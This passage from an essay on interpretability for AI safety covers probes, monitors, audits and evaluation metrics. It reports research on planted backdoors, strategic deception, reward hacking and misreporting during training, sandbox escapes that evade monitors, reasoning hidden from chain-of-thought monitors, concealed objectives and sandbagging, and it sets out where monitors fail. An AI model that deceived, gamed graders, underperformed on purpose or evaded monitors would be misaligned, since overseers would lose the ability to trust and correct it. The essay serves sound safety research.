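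One of Marks's projects shows how easy it is to overlook a good baseline. The task was to train a classifier to identify professions from short biographies without relying on gender, even though profession and gender were perfectly correlated in the labelled data. Marks and colleagues found units inside a language model that seemed related to gender and disabled them. They compared this with the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training worked about as well.

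In a fair fight, the rival methods must work with the same materials, so nobody may collect better data. This is a sensible way to test whether an insight is real. But a developer who wants a safer product can collect better data, and Marks concedes that doing so would have beaten the method. For a claim about safety, the right baseline is whatever the developer would otherwise have done with the same money and staff.

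*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. They also trained a third of the models to explain their rules truthfully and a third to give false explanations, and gave the rest no training in explaining themselves. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Some agents also received the output of a white-box tool, and others the model's own explanation. The table gives the percentage of decisions the agents predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

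| Information used | Truthful explanations | No training in explaining | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and the best white-box tool | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Ten decisions, given to a simple rule-searching program | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. A researcher who tested only those models, without asking them anything, would have credited the white-box tool with a gain of about six points. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, where a white-box tool appears to help only because nobody tried to get the same information by prompting.

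The best tool, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the decision, helped when explanations were missing or false. Other tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. But when explanations were false, a simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions did almost as well as the best tool, although its designers knew what form the rules took. The models were small and the rules artificial, so the gaps could be quite different in a real audit.

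In a follow-up post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that standard machine-learning methods are better for problems that people can easily detect from a model's behaviour. If so, testers should expect the baseline to do better on those problems, and look for the benefits of understanding mainly on problems that are hard to detect from behaviour.

### Unfamiliar inputs

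A tool may pass its tests only because the tests resemble the examples its makers used to build it. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction that reduces toxic language on a standard test set may fail on new slang or in other languages. A steering direction that stops working produces no error message, so the developer could keep relying on it for months.

Suppose the clinic's developer uses short English questions to build a detector of dangerous doses. A tester might try it on long conversations, questions in Spanish and messages from people trying to get past it. The tester should also run the baseline on these inputs, since it may get worse too. Research settings are often much simpler. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies of language models look only at the next word or word fragment a model produces, whereas a real answer contains many.

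### Cause and coverage

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. This happened because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for matches that occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for a language model with random weights. Although the model had learned nothing, a probe trained on its activations could predict, with some success, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Presumably the random arithmetic preserved some trace of the words in each sentence. The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. Marks recounts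 that saliency maps failed a check of this kind. They looked just as convincing on an untrained network, which suggests they mostly detected edges in the picture.

A stronger check is to change the component and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, and by more than when researchers change the same number of randomly chosen components. This check can also mislead, because the hydra effect can make an important component seem not to matter, and researchers sometimes find several incompatible explanations that all pass.

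How much the causal check matters depends on what the developer plans to do. A probe can give a useful warning even if, like the barometer, it predicts a behaviour without affecting it. But a repair won't remove a fault unless it changes one of the fault's causes. The check is still worth making for a probe used only to give warnings, since a pattern unconnected to the cause may be more likely to stop predicting the behaviour when conditions change.

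The last step is to report how much of the model the researchers examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who looked only at the components with the top 10 per cent of importance scores say they found no deception circuit among those components, rather than that none exists.

### Five dimensions for judging an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability results:

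- Attribution faithfulness is whether the importance that a method assigns to each component matches the effect of changing that component.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- Stability is whether the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as rewording the input or repeating the analysis from a different random starting point.
- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.
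- Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people to predict what the model will do or to repair its errors.

Researchers can put numbers on each of these. For causal validity, they replace the activations of some components with reference values, taken for example from other inputs, and measure how well the model still performs:

necessity = 1 − (score with the components replaced ÷ normal score)

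sufficiency = score with everything else replaced ÷ normal score

specificity = change in the target behaviour ÷ total change in the target and control behaviours

Suppose researchers think they have found the components that the clinic's model uses to register a patient's age. The model normally gives the right dose for 90 per cent of questions about children. When the researchers replace those components, the score falls by 72 points to 18 per cent, so necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. When they replace everything else instead, the score is 45 per cent, so sufficiency is 45/90, or 0.5. If replacing the age components also lowers the score for adult doses by 5 points and the score for general questions by 3, specificity is 72/(72 + 5 + 3), or 0.9.

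Even a repair with a specificity of 0.9 can spoil more answers than it corrects, because the score does not account for how often each behaviour occurs. A repair with the same profile might correct 72 in every 100 answers about children but spoil 5 in every 100 about adults. If the clinic gets 20 questions about adults for every one about a child, the repair spoils 100 answers for every 72 it corrects. The score also depends on which control behaviours the researchers include, and leaving out one that the repair damages would raise the score.

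None of the dimensions measures harm, but each bears on safety. Causal validity matters most for repairs, because it covers whether a change will work and what else the change will damage. Completeness matters most for showing that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism. Stability matters for any tool that must keep working after release. Attribution faithfulness matters less directly. If the scores are wrong, engineers will spend time on the wrong components.

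The measure closest to tractability, which falls under human interpretability, is how much more often people fix an error with the explanation than without it. Testers have to measure this with real users because, as Orgad and colleagues note, earlier work suggests that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

A result, such as the account of how the clinic's model recognises drug names, could do well on all five dimensions and still have no effect on safety. A monitor could also prevent a lot of harm while explaining very little. The five dimensions are therefore best used to judge whether an explanation is good enough for a particular purpose, alongside a separate measure of harm.

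### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's AI agents carry out 1,000,000 runs a month, and 100 of these contain a harmful act. Existing checks stop 70 of the acts, so 30 get through. All 30 come from a single fault, which the company's engineers would need 60 days to repair.

Researchers then offer two advances. One is a monitor that reads the model's activations and stops 10 of the 30 acts that the existing checks miss. The other is an insight into how the fault works, which cuts the repair time from 60 days to 15 and has no other effect. Assuming 30-day months, the results are as follows.

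| What the company does | Harmful acts getting through per month, before repair | Days until repair | Total before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Adds the monitor | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Uses the insight to repair sooner | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Does both | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Has the insight but never makes the repair | 30 | Never | No limit |

The monitor makes the system safer at once. The insight prevents 45 harmful acts before the repair, compared with 20 for the monitor, but it prevents none if the company never makes the repair. It leaves the monthly figure at 30, so someone who looked only at that figure during the first two weeks would conclude that the insight had achieved nothing.

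This ranking depends on one known fault causing all the harm. If the 30 acts came from many unrelated faults, or from faults nobody had noticed, repairing one fault faster would help much less, though the monitor might still work.

The monitor's benefit also depends on how many of the 30 acts it stops. A monitor that stopped 70 of the 100 would add nothing if they were the same 70 that were already being stopped. False alarms also reduce the benefit. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the monitor would interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs a month in order to stop 10 more harmful ones. If a second monitor that reads only the agents' outputs could stop 8 of the 30 for the same cost, the system would still be safer by 10 acts a month, but reading the activations would account for a gain of only 2, because the company could have had the rest without the advance.

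A fall from 30 to 20 after the company introduced the monitor could also be due to chance. With counts this small, two months would differ by 10 or more about one time in five even if nothing had changed, so the fall is weak evidence that the monitor works. The company would learn more by recording each act the monitor stopped and testing whether the old checks would have let it through.

### Proxy tasks

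Companies rarely have counts of harm as clear as these, and nobody can yet count the harm done by models that haven't been built. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues suggest testing a proxy task by asking whether success at it would make researchers more confident that they had made progress on the real goal.

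A proxy task can test understanding. Researchers might give a model a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it, or use their explanation of a behaviour to predict which small change to a prompt will stop it. In both cases, others can check whether the answer is wrong.

Researchers risk getting better at the proxy without getting better at the thing it stands for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that was deceiving people more carefully.

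When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested, the model's measured rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to roughly 8 per cent. Several other steering directions also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not lead it to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. If the researchers had only counted how often the model mentioned tests, all of these directions would have looked equally good. The opposite risk is that steering creates misbehaviour as a side effect instead of revealing it.

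Even knowing the rate of misbehaviour could make people safer only by influencing what Anthropic later decides to change or release. The more steps between a proxy task and harm in use, the more evidence a claim of safety generally needs, because any step may fail.

### Chosen examples

Results on even a well-chosen task can mislead if researchers report only their successes. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often present carefully selected examples, or behaviours on which a method does well, and leave out the failures. Readers then cannot tell how often the method works.

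*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), a study of AI models trained on biological data, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. It reports results for all 141 hypotheses the researchers tested about patterns inside the models. About 40 looked at least somewhat positive. Roughly 27 of these survived a first comparison with chance, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter one. A paper that presented only the 40 would have given a very different impression.

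Researchers can also introduce selection bias after the experiment if they try several outcomes, thresholds or groups of users and report only the one that improved. With 20 independent measures and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a useless monitor would show, on average, one "significant" gain. The simplest protection is to write down the outcome, the baseline and the test inputs before running the comparison, and publish the result either way.

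## Detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity

A monitor is a program that scores what an AI system is doing and raises an alarm when the score is too high. The company can then block the action, consult a second monitor or call a person. The monitor is typically another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A monitor can also read the model's activations. A monitor that works reduces harm without anyone having to repair the model, so detection is one of the most direct ways that access to a model's internals could make a system safer. It is less clear whether detection requires much understanding of how the model works.

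### Building a monitor from a probe

To build a monitor from a probe, a developer collects contrasting examples, fits a direction that separates their activations, and sets a threshold. The examples should differ only in the property of interest. In the earlier three-activation network, the angry French message had activations (7, 1, 1) and the calm French one had (4, −3, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4, 0), which points exactly along the anger direction.

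Suppose the developer had instead compared the angry English message, (3, 4, 1), with the calm French one. The difference, (−1, 7, 0), mixes anger with language. The angry French message and a calm English message with activations (0, 0, 1) would both score zero along this direction, so no threshold could separate them.

With real networks, developers use many examples from each group. They either subtract one group's average activations from the other's or use a training program to find the weights that best separate the groups. They then choose the threshold using a fresh set of examples, based on how many false alarms they can tolerate.

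### Probes that recognised a planted backdoor

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported an early success with models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A hidden trigger like this is called a backdoor.

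The probe's training examples contained no code or dates. One version used only two examples, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and then "yes". The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" example from those at the end of the "no" example, and used the difference to score coding requests before the model answered them.

This probe had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect ranking gives 100.

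The method correctly found nothing in the same model without the backdoor training. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUROC of 95.3 per cent. Picking out that direction required already knowing the answers, but its success shows how prominent the signal was. The researchers warned that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no such signal.

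*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested probes in more realistic situations. The researchers trained the probes on simple material, such as a model's responses when told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, when it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. AUROCs ranged from 96 to 99.9 per cent. This is better evidence than the backdoor result, though the researchers had still staged the deception.

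### A better detector with less understanding

A developer can also build a monitor from a sparse autoencoder by finding features that are more active on bad examples and using how strongly they activate as the score. Google DeepMind's team had expected this kind of classifier to hold up better on unfamiliar data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported the test in 2025. The detectors had to identify users' harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks that were not in their training data.

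An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A monitor that used a single feature from the autoencoder could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar requests, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

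The autoencoder's features did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They removed these differences, and acknowledge that doing so slightly favoured the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on them.

The detector that worked best therefore required less understanding. It used the model's internals, but nobody needed to know what else its direction represented or whether the model used it. In comments on the post, Marks argued that a probe used only as a classifier should count as a baseline involving no interpretability. If Marks is right, the result supports reading activations but weakens the case that developers need to understand them.

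Marks also thought the experiment provided little evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better classifier. A DeepMind researcher replied that recognising harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder had not found the right concepts.

Marks expects understanding to be more useful where developers cannot collect examples that isolate the problem. For example, developers may want to know whether a model gives the answer it has worked out to be true or the answer it expects its human assessor to believe. The two answers differ only when the assessor is wrong, and the assessor will then mislabel the examples. Another commenter doubted that developers would often lack suitable examples if they put as much effort into collecting them as into interpretability.

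Examples of harmful requests are easy to find or write, so a plain probe is a sensible way to detect them. Examples of a capable model carefully deceiving its developers are much harder to find. Developers can stage some, but then they face the same worry as with the planted backdoor. The case for understanding seems strongest to me here, although it still rests mostly on argument rather than results.

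### Probes in deployed systems

Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long prompts were particularly difficult. A model computes new activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a probe gives each token a score, and the developer has to combine the scores. The table shows results for three ways of doing this, and for asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the prompt instead. The probes also differ in some other respects. All figures are percentages.

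| Method | Short harmless coding requests flagged | Long harmless requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks hidden in a story missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the average score | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Probe using the highest single-token scores | 1.1 | 82.1 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Probe using the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

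Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can miss a short harmful request, because the request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using the highest score instead causes too many false alarms, since every extra token is another chance for one. Scoring short stretches of text mostly avoids both problems. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed the averaging probe's main weakness.

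Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe dismissed prompts with low scores, flagged those with high scores and sent the uncertain ones to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much, although the margins of error were wide.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares several companies' monitoring designs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a linear probe, smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens and pairs it with a classifier that needs more computing power. Alfano and colleagues built their own probe for Reflection AI's Beam model and trained it on more than a million labelled passages. It keeps a running summary of the conversation so that each score can reflect earlier messages.

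The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe then caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. But Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms, flagging 0.03 per cent of a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56 per cent for the probe. Language models also did better than the probe on isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed.

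The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, which was trained on a million examples, while Kimi K3 worked from written instructions and read each passage once. A text classifier trained on the same examples might have done as well, so the experiment does not show that the activations contained information missing from the text. The probe's clearer advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed its activations. A developer can therefore score every token and can often stop a harmful response before it begins.

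To estimate the probe's effect on safety, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of attack attempts that would succeed without raising an alarm fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. However, the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, and Kramár and colleagues report that their own methods do little against attackers who do. Both projects also dealt with harmful users, and it is still unknown whether such a probe would catch a model that was itself trying to avoid detection.

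### How rare misbehaviour turns good detectors into bad alarms

Take again the company whose AI agents misbehave in 100 of 1,000,000 runs a month, and suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad runs (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

(bad runs × recall) ÷ (bad runs × recall + harmless runs × false-alarm rate).

The monitor correctly flags 90 runs and wrongly flags 9,999, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. The table shows what happens at lower false-alarm rates, assuming a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm.

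| False-alarm rate | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of checking a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 1,680 |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | about 180 |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | about 32 |

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable monitor. The monitor in the first row could have an AUROC above 99 per cent, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce far more false alarms than anyone could check. For rare misbehaviour, recall at a very low false-alarm rate is a more useful measure. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks when they chose their thresholds.

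It takes a lot of data to show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. Another language model that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its false-alarm rate was 0.12 per cent. At that rate, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms in a million runs.

A second monitor can help by filtering out false alarms. If it kept 90 per cent of the real alarms in the first row and dismissed 99 per cent of the false ones, a person would have to check only about 180, of which 81 would be real. But this assumes that the second monitor doesn't misclassify the same runs as the first. Both might mistake security engineers testing their own systems for attackers, for example.

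### Monitoring a model's training with readable features

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company used sparse autoencoders to look for misbehaviour by a model during its training. Researchers listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). An automated system then built pairs of contrasting examples and used them to find the matching features.

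Researchers regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest strength that each feature reached. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest strength was in the top 1 per cent compared with a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded some groups, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

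This sorting addresses the same false-alarm problem. If researchers used 50 unrelated features and set each threshold so that 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts exceeded it, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

The system card gives three examples of what the method found. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be graded. In another, the model could not finish a task with the browser tools it had, so it found a way to run commands outside them. In the third, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature related to guilt became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding this could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

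In the first two transcripts, a reader could have noticed the suspicious commands, so the features mainly helped people decide which transcripts to read. The third is more interesting because emptying a file looks harmless. These cases show that the method can find real problems, but not how many it misses, or whether a language model reading the same transcripts would have found as many at the same cost.

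Features also take a lot of work to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the usual features were mostly about arithmetic, while the strongest new feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

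### Describing activations in words

An activation verbaliser avoids some of this work by producing a description that people can read directly. It is hard to train because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. One approach uses cases where researchers know part of the answer. For example, they might instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the verbaliser to answer questions about what the model was going to discuss. Verbalisers trained this way are called activation oracles. Researchers can train these oracles only on facts they already know, and have to hope that the oracles also work on facts they don't.

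In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no such answers, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether another model can use it to rebuild the original activations. The method uses three copies of a language model:

1. The target model stays fixed and supplies the activations.
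2. The verbaliser receives the target's activations for one token, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.

Training has two stages. Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote summaries of many pieces of text, each describing what a model reading the text would probably be attending to. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. In the second stage, the verbaliser earned a higher reward the closer the reconstruction came to the original, while the reconstructor learned from the verbaliser's new descriptions. The researchers measured progress by

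variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activations).

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. The first stage also kept the descriptions readable. In some early experiments without it, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

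The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For instance, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text did not mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. People could check these claims against the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about what the model was "thinking". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, therefore recommends confirming important findings by other methods.

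The descriptions can still reveal things a model does not write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to avoid macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

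Verbalisers take too much compute to run on everything. They generate about 500 tokens for each token they examine, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it can detect only the kind of problem its developers trained it to detect.

The methods may therefore work best together. Researchers could use features or a verbaliser to discover an unexpected problem in a few transcripts, collect examples of it, and train a probe to check all transcripts for it. Understanding the model would then have contributed to safety, even though the probe itself did not depend on that understanding.

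### As written reasoning becomes less informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which has given developers a fairly simple way to monitor them. In 2025 a large group of researchers recommended this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues) but warned that it might be fragile. Newer evidence supports the warning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested models for AISI before release. In December 2026 they reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

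凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

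Monitoring only a model's actions has also become less reliable. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can do), 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The tested version lacked its usual safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

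OpenAI's research suggests that the trend will continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models which predict text better after their initial training can also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can increase the model's control over what it writes. Improving text prediction and using reinforcement learning are both ordinary parts of making models more capable.

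Any reasoning a model doesn't write down still passes through its activations, so a monitor that reads them could in principle detect it. None of the deployed probes described above has been shown to do this for a model hiding its intentions, and a model trained against a probe might learn to evade it. But the alternatives are getting worse, which strengthens the complaint that researchers give up too easily on methods that today's black-box monitors outperform.

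It also means a probe can become more valuable without improving. Suppose a text monitor catches 90 of 100 bad runs, and a probe catches 5 of the remaining 10. A year later the text monitor catches only 50, and the same probe catches 25 of the other 50. The probe now prevents five times as much harm, but 25 bad runs get through instead of 5.

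## Searching a model for hidden faults before release

A monitor looks for kinds of misbehaviour that its developers already have in mind. Before releasing a model, a company also needs to know about faults that nobody has thought of. In an audit, investigators search for these faults without knowing what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. They may talk to the model, set it tasks, search its training data or examine its activations.

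An audit's quality is hard to judge, because investigators who find nothing may have examined a sound model or missed a fault. Researchers therefore hold auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

### A planted objective

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, its training data included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones,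 such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The game tested teams with black-box and white-box access, and three of the four found the objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success relied crucially on access to the training data. The result is therefore weaker evidence that understanding a model's internals is useful, because anyone who searched the data for "reward model" would find the fictitious paper.

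A follow-up replaced the human teams with AI agents and raised a similar doubt about sparse autoencoders. Agents with an autoencoder succeeded only when its training data included the invented documents, so the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried the task with a verbaliser trained on general text, without the invented documents. Agents that could only talk to the model and use the verbaliser sometimes found the root cause. Agents with earlier tools could not reliably do this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the verbaliser described this as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected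 the biases.

The verbaliser did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases. Its output also depended on the layer used, since verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often found the fictitious paper almost at once, and the verbaliser was nearly a distraction. This suggests that the verbaliser would be most useful to outside auditors, who often have no access to training data, or for faults that no single document describes.

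### White-box tools against black-box tools

Testing a tool on one planted fault gives limited evidence of how well it works. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B with 14 hidden behaviours among them. For example, one model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invented citations about AI safety. Some models learned their behaviour from demonstrations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either examples of good concealment or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

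An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
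| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual markers of a conversation. In the second method, the model writes what the user might say next. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. The helper is another model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. None of these methods requires access to the model's activations.

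Steering towards honesty does require it, and was the most harmful tool. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the model had been trained. For models that had learned from documents and from examples of concealment, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models that had learned from demonstrations instead, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confessions, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

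One model criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance that prompted the agent to ask about policy. This interpretability tool did better than chat alone but worse than text completion with a helper, which found the behaviour 15 times. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. Having the model write the user's messages did help, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

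The agent often had more trouble using evidence than finding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the tests' expected answers. The autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The comparison may be a little unfair to white-box methods. The black-box tools' helper wrote new prompts from the agent's hints, whereas the autoencoder and the activation oracle (a verbaliser that answers questions) read activations from the same 50 general prompts. The black-box tools were no better than chat until they had a helper, so a similar helper might improve the white-box tools too. A more capable agent might also make better use of the evidence. Even so, a company choosing among these tools would get the most from the black-box ones, except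 on the hardest models, where none of them would help much.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Companies test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and they choose safeguards partly based on the results. If a model hid its abilities in these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, the company could release it with too few safeguards.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether investigators could detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless their input contained a hidden password, and three were harmless. The investigators had 160 person-hours to tell the two kinds apart.

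The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperformers. Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate the answers of a smaller, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. One of the harmless models was a copy of that smaller model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators found its failures suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

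Probes gave the best evidence in this round. Cedar scored high on a probe for deception across many tests, more consistently than any other model. The probe was right about Cedar, but nobody could show that it was right, so the investigators did not trust it enough to let it affect their verdict. The other team had taught two of the models to overuse double negatives, expecting this to set off the probes, and it did. The investigators could see what caused these false alarms but could not correct for them.

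In a second round, the investigators had 80 more hours and could train the models. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the investigators identified it as an underperformer. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. Later analysis found that the same method would have raised the other underperformer's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it was holding back.

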